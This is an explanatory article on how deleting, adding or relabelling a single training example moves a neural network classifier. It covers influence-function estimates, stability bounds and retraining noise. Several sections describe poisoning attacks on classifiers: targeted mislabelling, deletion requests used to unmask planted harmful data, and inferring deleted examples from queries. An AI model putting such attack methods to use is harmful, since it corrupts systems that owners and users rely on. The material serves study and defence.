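# Changing a trained neural network classifier with one example: unlearning, online updates and wrong labels

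## A trained classifier and three ways to change it with one example

A neural network classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or tissue scans into those with and without a tumour. Its sorting rules are a long list of numbers that a training procedure sets from a collection of examples. Each example is an input and its label, the class that somebody has declared correct. Changing the examples can therefore change the classifier, and the smallest such change involves a single example. Somebody can have one example removed after training, train the finished model further on one new example, or give one example a wrong label. All three happen in ordinary use, and attackers can exploit them. They bear on model integrity, the assurance that a deployed model is the one its owner approved.

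### How training sets the numbers

Suppose a photo-sharing service wants to sort pictures into ten classes, including cat, dog and truck. It collects 10,000 pictures from its users, a thousand per class, and pays annotators to label them. It sets aside another 1,000 labelled pictures as a test set, which it does not use for training. Its classifier has the dimensions of a common teaching example used in Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier takes in 3,072 numbers. It outputs ten scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Like many classifiers, it also rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

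A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it uses to turn a picture into scores. The web page for Stanford's CS231n course runs a small network live, with 7,000 parameters in 17 layers. The service could use this network.

Each possible picture is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The decision boundary between cat and dog is the set of points where the cat and dog scores tie for the highest. In the simplest classifiers, whose scores are weighted sums of the pixel values, the boundaries are flat. The University of Washington's *Lecture 3* shows them as hyperplanes dividing the space. In a network with several layers, the boundaries can bend. When the parameters change, the boundary moves, and any picture that ends up on the other side changes class.

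Training needs a measure of error, which is the loss. A common choice takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. If a cat picture gets 0.97 for cat, its loss is about 0.03; if it gets 0.001, its loss is about 6.9. Gradient descent then reduces the loss in small steps. For every parameter it works out the slope, meaning how fast the loss rises as that parameter grows, and moves the parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

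$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla \ell(\theta_{\text{old}}; x, y)$$

Here θ is the list of parameters, ℓ is the loss on input x with label y, and ∇ℓ, the gradient, is the list of slopes. The learning rate η scales each step. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* notes that training usually averages the gradient over a batch of 10 to 1,000 examples. With batches of 100, the service needs 100 steps for one pass through its 10,000 pictures, and each picture is used in one of those steps. The service repeats these passes until the loss hardly falls any more.

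One picture thus makes up one ten-thousandth of the average loss, but its effect on the result can be much smaller or larger. A picture that the network already classifies with confidence has a gradient close to zero and barely changes the parameters, while an odd or wrongly labelled picture can change them a lot. Influence formulas estimate the change from adding, removing or relabelling one example.

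### One picture deleted, added or relabelled

One of the 10,000 pictures is a user's photograph of a tabby cat. If the user asks for its removal, deleting the file does not change the parameters, which training has already shaped. The service has to unlearn the picture, which means changing the model so that it behaves as if the picture had never been in the training data. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses a model trained from scratch on the remaining data, here 9,999 pictures, as the reference point. Full retraining produces such a model but requires repeating the whole training process. Approximate methods adjust the existing parameters and aim for a model close to the retrained one.

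In an online update, a new picture arrives after training, and the service applies the gradient step above to it, once or several times. The new picture's gradient alone sets the direction of each step, and the learning rate scales it, whereas in retraining on 10,001 pictures the new one would contribute only one part in 10,001 of the average loss. The order in which pictures arrive also matters. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, point out that each step starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so altering one item in a stream affects every later version of the model. They studied linear classifiers with two classes, but the point follows from the update rule, so it also applies to networks.

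The third manipulation changes the tabby's label from cat to truck before training and leaves the pixels alone. This amounts to deleting a correctly labelled example and adding a mislabelled one in its place. Suppose a network trained on the correct labels gives the tabby a probability of 0.97 for cat and 0.001 for truck. Under the new label, the loss on the tabby rises from 0.03 to 6.9, and further training would push the parameters towards classifying this cat, and perhaps others like it, as a truck.

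### Who can do it, and what they control

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attackers of machine learning systems by whether they can query the model and whether they control the training data, labels, model, source code or inputs at the time of use. Slightly finer distinctions are useful for a single training example.

| Who | Input | Label | Timing | Update procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
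| User with a deletion right | Only if the user supplied the picture | Usually not | Chooses when to ask | No |
| Contributor to a data stream | Yes | Sometimes | Chooses when to send, perhaps not when the service trains | No |
| Annotator | No | Yes | Little | No |
| Insider at the service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Liu and colleagues cite the European GDPR, Japan's APPI and California's CCPA as sources of a user's legal right to have personal data deleted. A deletion request, which demands that the operator unlearn a named example, is usually an exercise of that right, but it can also be the final step of an attack. In one scheme they describe, a contributor plants harmful examples in the training data together with others that mask their effect, then asks for the masking examples to be removed. This leaves a model trained on the harmful data. Checking that the pictures named in the request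 were in the training set doesn't prevent this attack, because the model did train on them. The check does help against a cruder attack, in which the attacker asks the service to unlearn an altered picture that it never trained on.

People who contribute data to a stream have their own motives. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) gives two examples of such settings: e-commerce systems that collect data from their surroundings, and federated learning, where many parties train a shared model on data they keep private. A hostile contributor, or someone who intercepts the stream, may have more or less control over when examples arrive. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) distinguishes an attacker who knows the entire stream and can insert examples at any position from one who knows only the past and must use positions fixed in advance. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard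 (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, also assume that the attacker doesn't know future items, which seems closer to what an ordinary user of the photo service could do.

An attacker who controls the input may not control the label. NIST's example is malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but anti-virus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels. Such an attacker can change only the input, so they need a crafted example, one whose pixels (or bytes) damage the classifier even when the label is correct.

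Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, observe that an adversary among outsourced annotators can manipulate only labels, and that annotators can make the same systematic errors innocently when they misread the guidelines for telling two classes apart. The service cannot tell from the label alone whether an error was deliberate. Relabelling can also repair a trained network. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) describes correcting wrong labels this way in an image network with 1.8 million parameters. The method can mitigate label poisoning, but no technique tested could sufficiently undo 10,000 wrong labels.

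Insiders make it hard to argue that one example cannot do much. Someone who controls the update procedure can raise the learning rate a hundredfold or repeat the update step on the same picture until the prediction changes. An insider who can edit the parameters directly doesn't need an example.

In each of these cases, an honest change and a hostile one can involve the same computation and have the same effect on the parameters. They differ in who authorised the change and why, which cannot be determined from the model. Honest changes should also affect the model differently depending on their purpose. Goel and colleagues note that deleting sound but private data typically reduces accuracy somewhat, whereas removing corrupted data should improve predictions on the inputs that the corruption affected.

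### Five measures of size

The most literal measure of the change is the Euclidean distance between the old parameters θ and the new parameters θ′, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each parameter.

$$\|\theta' - \theta\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (\theta'_j - \theta_j)^2}$$

Measuring the distance between two sets of parameters requires access to both, and the result can be misleading. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, can produce a large distance without changing any score.

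The other measures look at outputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey many of them, and most need nothing beyond the ability to query both models. For the change in class scores, let s(x) be the list of ten scores for picture x before the manipulation and s′(x) the list afterwards. The measure averages the difference over N pictures:

$$\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \|s'(x_i) - s(x_i)\|$$

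If the scores are probabilities and the bars mean the sum of absolute differences, the result lies between 0 and 1.

A prediction flip is an input whose predicted class changes when the model is changed. The share of prediction flips, also called churn or disagreement in the research literature, is the number of flips divided by N. Flips count whether or not either prediction was right. Test accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly. The loss of test accuracy is the accuracy before the change minus the accuracy after it, which is different from the loss that training minimises.

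Accuracy can stay nearly the same while many predictions change, because new errors and new successes cancel out. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) considers two models with accuracies of 90% and 91%. On the service's 1,000 test pictures, that means 100 errors and 90 errors. If the second model keeps all the first one's correct predictions and fixes ten errors, at least ten predictions flip. If the two models err on entirely different pictures, 190 flip. A one-point difference in accuracy is therefore compatible with anywhere from 1% to 19% of predictions flipping. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) concludes more generally that churn can't be determined from test accuracy, although it can't exceed the sum of the two error rates.

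The last measure concerns one target input, the picture whose prediction an attacker wants to change. The attack succeeds if the model now gives that picture the class the attacker wanted. Over many trials, researchers can report the share of attacks that succeed.

These measures can give very different results for the same change, as an invented example shows. An attacker wants the service to classify a photograph of a dog as a cat. The model scores the photograph 0.46 for dog and 0.45 for cat, so it lies close to the boundary. The attacker gets one training picture relabelled, and the retrained model differs from the old one by 0.0001 in each of its 7,000 parameters, a distance of about 0.008. On every picture, the leading class loses 0.01 of probability and the runner-up gains it, so the average change in class scores is 0.01. None of the 1,000 test pictures lies close enough to the boundary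 to flip, so the share of flips is zero and test accuracy is unchanged. But the attacker's photograph now scores 0.45 for dog and 0.46 for cat, so the attack has succeeded. If the photograph had been in the test set, accuracy would have dropped by a tenth of a percentage point.

A picture's score for cat can also fall from 0.97 to 0.70, a large change, without changing the predicted label. Similarly, an online update with far too high a learning rate might ruin accuracy across all ten classes without producing the particular error an attacker wanted. NIST distinguishes attacks that degrade a whole model, which usually show up in standard metrics such as accuracy, from targeted poisoning, which alters predictions on only a small number of chosen inputs. An owner who monitors only accuracy would notice the damage from the online update but miss the misclassified dog picture.

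### Two questions of detection

If the service holds an approved copy of the model, it can compare that file with the current one and find even a tiny difference in one parameter. An outside auditor who can only send in pictures has a harder job, and may use fingerprint queries, which are inputs chosen because their predictions are likely to change if somebody alters the model. A change isn't necessarily a fault. A service that learns from new uploads changes its model on purpose, perhaps every day, and so does one that honours deletion requests, so the owner needs a record of approved changes to compare against. If the tabby was labelled truck from the start, the approved copy already contains the error, and there is no earlier, clean version to compare it with.

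The other question is which example caused the change. This can be worth asking even when the answer to the first question is no, since an owner may find a wrong label by inspecting the data without ever noticing an odd prediction. It can also be very hard to answer, even when the change is obvious. Two networks trained on identical data will usually differ because of random starting values, the order of the data and the hardware. The owner has to distinguish the effect of one picture in 10,000 from this retraining noise.

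Attackers also ask the second question. Liu and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker queries a model before and after unlearning, compares the two sets of scores for a given picture and infers whether that picture was the one deleted. The service can make this harder by returning only the highest score, but one version of the attack needs only the predicted class. Returning less also gives an honest auditor less information.

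## Calculating how far one example moves a model

Retraining without a picture shows how much it mattered, but every picture needs its own training run, and random variation between runs can hide the picture's effect. Statisticians in the 1970s and 1980s had a shortcut for linear models, the influence function, which uses only the finished model to estimate what retraining would produce. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning. It works very well for simple classifiers but often fails to predict the effect of retraining deep networks, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

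### From one example to a shift in the parameters

Suppose training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n examples, where z stands for an input together with its label:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i)$$

At the minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training would minimise R(θ) + εℓ(θ; z) instead. Setting ε to −1/n cancels the example's share of the average, which is the same as removing it. Setting ε to +1/n adds a new example. (The sum is still divided by n, not n − 1 or n + 1, but rescaling a function doesn't move its minimum.)

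The extra weight shifts the minimum by some amount Δ, and the slope has to be zero at the new minimum too:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta) + \varepsilon \nabla \ell(\hat\theta + \Delta; z) = 0$$

If the shift is small, the slope of R changes by roughly the curvature times the distance. The curvature is the matrix H of second derivatives of R, also known as the Hessian. Its entry in row j and column k is the rate at which the slope for parameter j changes as parameter k grows. Since the slope at θ̂ was zero, the first term is about HΔ. In the second term, the example's gradient at the new minimum differs from its gradient g at the old one by an amount proportional to Δ, and multiplying this by ε makes it small enough to ignore. That leaves HΔ + εg ≈ 0, or

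$$\Delta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} g$$

Removing and adding an example then have equal and opposite effects, and relabelling combines the two:

$$\Delta_{\text{remove}} \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g \qquad \Delta_{\text{add}} \approx -\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g \qquad \Delta_{\text{relabel}} \approx -\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} (g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{old}})$$

Removal moves the parameters in a direction that raises the loss on the removed example. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the resistance of the other training examples. In directions where a shift would quickly raise their losses, the curvature is high and the parameters hardly move. The derivation of the relabelling formula moves weight gradually from the old version of the example to the new one, so it doesn't require the label itself to change by an infinitesimal amount, which would be impossible.

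An online update skips the refitting and applies a single gradient step:

$$\Delta_{\text{online}} = -\eta\, g$$

This expression contains neither n nor H, so the other examples affect the step only through the current parameters, which they helped to produce. There are also hybrid methods. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* gives two ways to correct a wrong label in a finished model. One multiplies the difference between the two gradients by a small constant, much like an online step, and the operator has to tune that constant. The other uses the inverse Hessian and needs no tuning, but it requires an invertible H.

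### The four changes in a model with one weight

Logistic regression is a two-class classifier that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Take a version with a single trainable weight w and a fixed offset b, so that the probability of class 1 is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wx + b)}}$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to w is (p − y)x, where p is the probability the model gives to class 1 and y is the label, either 1 or 0. Let n be 10,000 and H be 0.1. One example has x = 1 and belongs to class 1, and the model gives it p = 0.95. Its gradient is −0.05 with the correct label (y = 1) and 0.95 with the wrong one (y = 0).

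| Change | Calculation | Shift in w |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the example and refit | −0.05 / (10,000 × 0.1) | −0.00005 |
| Relabel the example and refit | −(0.95 + 0.05) / (10,000 × 0.1) | −0.001 |
| One online step, correct label | −0.01 × (−0.05) | +0.0005 |
| One online step, wrong label | −0.01 × 0.95 | −0.0095 |

The online rows use a learning rate of 0.01 and a newly arrived example with the same input.

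Relabelling moves the weight twenty times as far as removal because the model is confident in the correct label. The gradients under the correct and wrong labels always differ by exactly x, but the gradient under the correct label shrinks as the model becomes more certain. If the model gives the correct label probability p, the factor is 1/(1 − p), which is 2 when the model is undecided and 1,000 when p is 0.999. Mislabelling an easy picture therefore moves this kind of model as far as mislabelling a hard picture with an equally large x, even though deleting the easy picture would change almost nothing.

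The online steps are ten times as large as the corresponding refits. Adding a correctly labelled copy and refitting would raise the weight by 0.00005, compared with 0.0005 for the online step. Adding a mislabelled copy and refitting would lower it by 0.00095, compared with 0.0095. The gradient cancels when one formula is divided by the other, so the ratio is η × n × H, which here is 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.1 = 10. With the same curvature and learning rate, the ratio would be 1,000 for a million training examples and 1 for a thousand. A larger training set therefore reduces the effect of one example on a refit but not on a single online step, though later steps on other data may undo some of the online shift.

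With many parameters, H is a matrix and the ratio depends on the direction. In a direction with curvature 0.1, the online step is again ten times the refit. In a nearly flat direction with curvature 0.00001, refitting would move the parameters a thousand times as far as the online step, because moving that way barely changes the average loss on the other examples. So the online update doesn't always move the parameters farther than refitting does. A shift along a flat direction can still change the prediction on an input unlike those in the training set.

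### When a shift changes a prediction

A parameter shift matters to a user only through the class scores. To a first approximation, the score of class k on input x changes by the product of that score's gradient and the shift, ∇s_k(x) · Δ. Suppose a is the predicted class and b the runner-up. Their difference in score is the input's margin, and the prediction flips from a to b only if the shift closes the whole of it:

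$$\big(\nabla s_b(x) - \nabla s_a(x)\big) \cdot \Delta \;>\; s_a(x) - s_b(x)$$

In the one-weight model, the difference between the two scores is wx + b. For the example with probability 0.95, this margin is the logarithm of 0.95/0.05, about 2.94. Relabelling the example reduces its margin by 0.001 and its probability from 0.95 to 0.94995. Other inputs with x between −1 and 1 can flip only if their margins are below 0.001, which corresponds to a probability below 0.50025 for the predicted class. For the online step with the wrong label, the threshold is a margin of 0.0095, or a probability of about 0.5024. If the margins of 1,000 test inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 10, the expected number below the threshold would be about 1 for the online step and 0.1 for the relabelling. An insider would have to repeat the online step about 390 times to make the model misclassify the example itself.

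Koh and Liang combine these calculations into one estimate of how adding weight to a training example changes the loss on a test example. In logistic regression with labels of +1 and −1, it is a product of a few readable terms:

$$-\,y_{\text{test}}\, y \;\cdot\; (1 - p_{\text{test}}) \;\cdot\; (1 - p) \;\cdot\; x_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} x$$

Here p and p_test are the probabilities that the model gives to the correct labels of the two examples. The influence is small if the model is confident about either one. The last term measures how similar the two inputs are, adjusted through H for how strongly the other data resist changes to the model. This adjustment can reverse the term's sign. Koh and Liang trained such a model to tell handwritten ones from sevens. When they left out H, every training image of a seven appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a seven, because pixel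 values are never negative. With H included, many sevens were harmful. They differed so much from the test image, in the model's terms, that training on them made the model less likely to classify that image as a seven. Koh and Liang also used the gradient of this influence to design training images that flip chosen predictions.

### A guarantee of order 1/n

The influence formula estimates how far one example moves a model, but the model's owner may want an upper bound that holds for every example. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues prove one under two assumptions about the loss. The first is that it is λ-strongly convex, which implies that moving the parameters a distance d from the minimum of the average loss raises the average loss by at least (λ/2)d². The second is that it is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the parameters a distance d changes the loss on any example by at most Ld.

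The proof is short. Replace one of the n examples and let d be the distance between the old minimum and the new one. The two averages differ in a single term, and each minimum is at least as good as the other on its own average. It follows that the new minimum can raise the old average by no more than 2Ld/n. But strong convexity requires a rise of at least (λ/2)d². Both can be true only if

$$d \le \frac{4L}{\lambda n}$$

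The loss on any input then changes by at most 4L²/(λn). This limit covers relabelling, which is one way of replacing an example. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009) has a version with half the constant, 2/(λn). It applies to models such as logistic regression whose loss changes by at most one unit per unit of score and whose inputs have length at most one.

Strong convexity requires the curvature to stay above a fixed positive value everywhere, not only at the minimum. Logistic regression alone doesn't satisfy this, because the curvature of its loss approaches zero as the model grows more confident. Practitioners usually ensure strong convexity by adding weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² that discourages large parameters. If the penalty guaranteed a curvature of at least 0.01 in a model with 10,000 examples, the tighter limit would be 0.02. That is twenty times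 the shift of 0.001 from relabelling in the worked example, where the curvature at the minimum was 0.1. The limit is loose because it allows for the worst possible example and the lowest possible curvature.

Bousquet and Elisseeff derive a similar limit for deletion in *Stability and Generalization*. It covers methods that combine a convex loss with a penalty of λ times the squared norm, including support vector machines, which separate two classes with as wide a gap as possible. Deleting one example changes the score on every input by at most κ²/(2λn), where κ² bounds the size of the inputs, so it cannot change a predicted label whose score is further than this from zero. They also explain why no such limit exists for the labels themselves. A label either changes or stays the same, so its greatest possible change is either 0 or 1 and cannot shrink gradually as n grows.

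The online step also has a limit, ηL, which does not depend on n. In the worked example the limit is 0.01, and the step with the wrong label is close to it at 0.0095.

These results apply to a model at the exact minimum of its loss, but most networks stop training before they reach it. *Train faster, generalize better* (2015) analyzes the gradient steps instead. For a convex loss, its bound on the effect of one example loosens as the sum of the step sizes grows. For a strongly convex loss, the bound holds however long training lasts. The analysis extends to non-convex losses if the number of steps grows no faster than n raised to a power slightly above one. This suggests that brief training limits the effect of one example even in a network, but the photo service can't use it to calculate the effect of a particular picture.

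### Testing the formula on networks

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. A model with 10 parameters, like the one in an early statistics paper, has a Hessian with 100 entries. The photo service's 7,000 parameters give 49 million entries, and a network with 3.3 million parameters has about eleven trillion. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix because they need only the product of its inverse and one gradient, which they approximate by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector. Each multiplication by a single example's Hessian takes about as long as computing that example's gradient. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* reports using this technique to update a network with 3.3 million parameters in less than 30 seconds.

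To test the estimates, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. They chose a misclassified test image, found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained the model with each of these removed in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. They repeated the test on a small network with 2,616 parameters that had not reached a minimum after 500,000 training steps, and the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. This second result was encouraging, but it covered only the 100 most influential images and a network that was tiny by modern standards.

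Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested a wider range of networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They began with a network trained on measurements of iris flowers, which was small enough for them to compute the Hessian exactly. With weight decay, the estimates ranked the training examples almost as retraining did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation fell to 0.51 without weight decay. Widening a network of this kind from 8 to 50 units per layer reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it. Approximating the inverse Hessian could not explain these failures, because they used the exact Hessian.

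On MNIST, again with weight decay and the test image that had the highest loss, the ordinary correlation was 0.95 for a small network like Koh and Liang's but 0.24 for ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers. The correlation also depended on the test image. For LeNet, an older and smaller network, it was 0.83 on the highest-loss image and 0.28 on one with a median loss. Neither depth nor weight decay accounts for all the variation. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the correlation for ResNet-50 was 0.46, and a 13-layer network had a higher correlation without weight decay (0.79) than with it (0.67).

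Basu and colleagues mostly tested the training examples with the largest estimated influence. For examples around the 30th percentile in the small MNIST network, the correlation between estimated and actual influence dropped sharply. An ordinary user's deletion request probably concerns an example like these, so the estimate for it may be poor even if the network passes the usual test.

At larger scale, it is hard to measure the true effect of removing an example. Basu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet and found correlations below 0.15 between the formula's estimates and the results of retraining, for both test images they tried. They then trained the original model for two more passes without removing any photographs. The loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Changes this large can easily hide the effect of removing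 one photograph, so the low correlations might reflect errors in the formula, noise in the retraining, or both.

### A different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, broke the gap between the formula and retraining into five parts. Three come from the formula answering a different question from the one that retraining answers:

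- Retraining usually starts from the original initialisation, while the formula describes a small move from the finished parameters. A non-convex loss has many minima, and the two can end up in different ones.
- The Hessian of a network often cannot be inverted, so researchers add a damping term λ to the curvature in every direction. This keeps the new parameters close to the old ones. Damping of 0.001 makes little difference where the curvature is 0.1, but where it is 0.00001, it cuts the estimated shift about a hundredfold.
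- If training stopped early, retraining also continues the unfinished training, and much of the resulting change has nothing to do with the removed example.

The other two are approximation errors, because the formula replaces a curved response with a straight line and the inverse Hessian is only approximated. Bae and colleagues found that, in every network they tested, the three differences in the question had a larger effect than these two errors.

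They then wrote down the question that the formula does answer, and called its solution the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It starts from the finished parameters θˢ and minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i),\, f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\,\ell(\theta; z) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

f is the list of the network's outputs. The first term penalises changes from the finished model's outputs on the training inputs. D_i, the Bregman divergence, measures how far the loss on example i exceeds a straight-line extrapolation of that loss from the network's old output on the example. With the usual loss for classifiers, minimising the first term is equivalent to training the network on its own earlier probabilities instead of the true labels. The middle term raises the loss on the example to be removed, and the last keeps the parameters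 near their old values. When nothing is removed, the finished model is the exact minimum, even if its training stopped early.

Researchers estimate the solution by replacing H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs as functions of the parameters. The estimated shift from removing the example is then (1/n)(G + λI)⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix. For common losses G has no negative curvature, so G + λI has an inverse for any positive λ. When the damping λ is very large, λI dominates G and the shift is close to g/(nλ), which is an online step in reverse with a learning rate of 1/(nλ).

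Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, for networks trained on MNIST, and compared the estimated changes in test loss with three kinds of actual change.

| Network | Correlation with retraining from the start | Correlation with further training from the finished model | Correlation with PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
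| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals per network, sampling error could shift a correlation near zero by 0.2 or more, so the differences between networks in the first two columns mean little. The contrast with the last column is too large to be chance, but it is partly expected because the formula is derived as a straight-line approximation to PBRF. The comparison mainly tests whether that approximation is good enough. It usually is, though less so for rankings. LeNet's correlation with PBRF is 0.93, but its rank correlation is only 0.52.

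The two studies disagree on some facts as well as on interpretation. Basu and colleagues report that retraining from scratch and retraining from the finished parameters gave similar results, and they used the second method, which takes less computation, as their reference. Bae and colleagues find that the starting point is one of the main sources of disagreement. They also saw no strong relation between depth and the size of the errors. The choice of examples may explain some of the difference between the studies, since a randomly chosen picture has a much smaller effect than one of the most influential, and a different starting point can hide a small effect more easily. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the cause of the fragility still unclear and re-examined the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate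 the estimates.

Whether PBRF is an acceptable substitute depends on the purpose. Someone searching for influential or mislabelled examples needs a good ranking of candidates, and the effects of extra training would only interfere with it. Bae and colleagues argue for this reason that the formula can be more useful than retraining. The argument is weaker for a deletion request, because PBRF deliberately preserves the finished model's outputs on the training inputs, including whatever the model learned about them from the deleted picture. An operator who reports a small estimated influence has shown that a gentle adjustment would change little, but a retrained model might still classify some inputs differently.

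Later work has mostly kept the formula and accepted the new interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the damped Gauss–Newton version to trace the behaviour of language models to their training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, states that the original form performs poorly in practice and presents PBRF as the way to drop its unrealistic assumptions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) calls the original formula undefined for modern networks, because they have no unique minimum and training rarely stops at a minimum. It treats the damped version as the exact influence for PBRF rather than an approximation to the old quantity. This gives the mathematics a better justification but does not make the estimates any better at predicting retraining. Curvature also remains useful for editing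 models. *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* (Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong, 2025) uses the diagonal of the Hessian to choose which parameters the unlearning update changes.

Calculating the online step requires none of these methods. Its size is the learning rate times a gradient that any training program already computes, even if the loss is not convex or training stopped early. The photo service can apply the step to a copy of its network, run the test pictures through both versions and count how many get a different label.

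## Measured effects of one example against the noise of retraining

The service can attribute any labels that change after an online step to that step, because nothing else differs between the two versions of the network. The effect of deleting or relabelling a picture before training is harder to measure, because the service has to compare two separate training runs and retraining noise can hide the effect. The noise hides it more easily when more predictions flip between runs on the same data.

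### How far identical trainings disagree

Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured this noise one source at a time in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. They trained a 14-layer network on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The starting values of the parameters, the order of the images, and the cropping and mirroring of each image were all random. The graphics processor added a little more randomness, because its fastest routines don't give exactly the same result every time. In one test of a single operation, the outputs differed by 0.003%.

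For each source of randomness, Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks, varying that source and holding the others fixed. The networks were about 90% accurate, and pairs of them disagreed on an average of 10.5% to 10.7% of the test images, whichever source varied. Tiny variations in the processor's arithmetic caused about as much disagreement as new starting values.

To find the smallest change that would have this effect, they changed the starting value of one parameter in the first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, the accuracies of the original network and one altered in this way already differed by more than ten percentage points. By the end of training the gap had shrunk to 0.12 points, but networks whose starting values differed only by such one-bit changes still disagreed on 10.6%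 of the test images.

Other networks were more or less noisy, as these average disagreements between pairs show:

| Network and data | All random sources varied | One-bit change only |
|---|---|---|
| 6-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 20.1% | 19.8% |
| 14-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| 18-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Small network, MNIST digits | 0.56% | 0.30% |
| 18-layer network, ImageNet | 20.7% | 20.6% |

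A linear classifier changed none of its test predictions after a one-bit change, but adding a single hidden layer brought the noise back. Language models also show this noise. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a model with 300 million parameters varied by a similar amount whether the researchers changed the starting values, the order of the data or both. However, they trained only five models for each case.

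If the service responds to a deletion request by retraining a network like the 14-layer one from scratch with new random choices, about one prediction in ten will change. About as many would change if it retrained with the picture still included.

### Many retrainings or one fixed seed

One way to separate the effect of an example from the noise is to average over many runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes the output of a retrained model as

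$$f(S, \xi) = F(S) + \varepsilon(S, \xi)$$

where S is the training set, ξ stands for all the random choices, F(S) is the average output over those choices, and ε is noise that averages to zero. The effect of deleting a picture is the difference between F with the picture and F without it. Each estimate of F gets more precise only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, gives this as one reason why measuring influence by deletion is so expensive.

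Suppose half of the service's possible networks classify a certain test picture as a dog, and deleting the tabby would lower that share to 49%. With R training runs that include the tabby and R that don't, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/R). Reducing the error to half a percentage point, which is half the effect, requires 20,000 runs of each kind. For a picture on which 99% of the networks agree, about 800 of each would give the same precision.

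Testing the same two networks on more pictures doesn't separate the effect of one example from the noise of retraining. All of a network's predictions come from one training run, so their errors are correlated and don't reliably cancel out.

Some researchers reduce the noise by pairing runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment on GPT-2, a small language model, with 1,024 training sequences. For each of 50 sets of random choices, the researchers trained one model on all the sequences and 50 others each missing one sequence, for 2,550 runs in total. Models in the same set shared their starting values and the order and grouping of the data. Pairing helps as long as the paired models stay similar during training. It may work well for brief training in small steps, as in this experiment, which made only three passes through the data. It would help much less in Summers and Dinneen's networks,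 where even a one-bit difference made two networks disagree about as often as unrelated ones.

An alternative that takes less computation is to fix the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, so that every run makes the same choices. The service must also switch off processor routines whose results can vary between runs, a change that slowed training by about 15% in Summers and Dinneen's case. Training twice on the same data then produces the same network. If the service removes the tabby, retrains and gets a different prediction, the removal must have caused the change.

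But this doesn't show that anything about the tabby mattered. Changing one bit of one parameter also flips predictions under a fixed seed, and removing a picture disturbs training more, because it changes the average gradient of every batch that contained the picture and may move other pictures into different batches. To show that the picture's content made the difference, a researcher would need a control, such as removing other pictures or changing one bit with all the pictures in place. Even then, the result may not hold under another seed.

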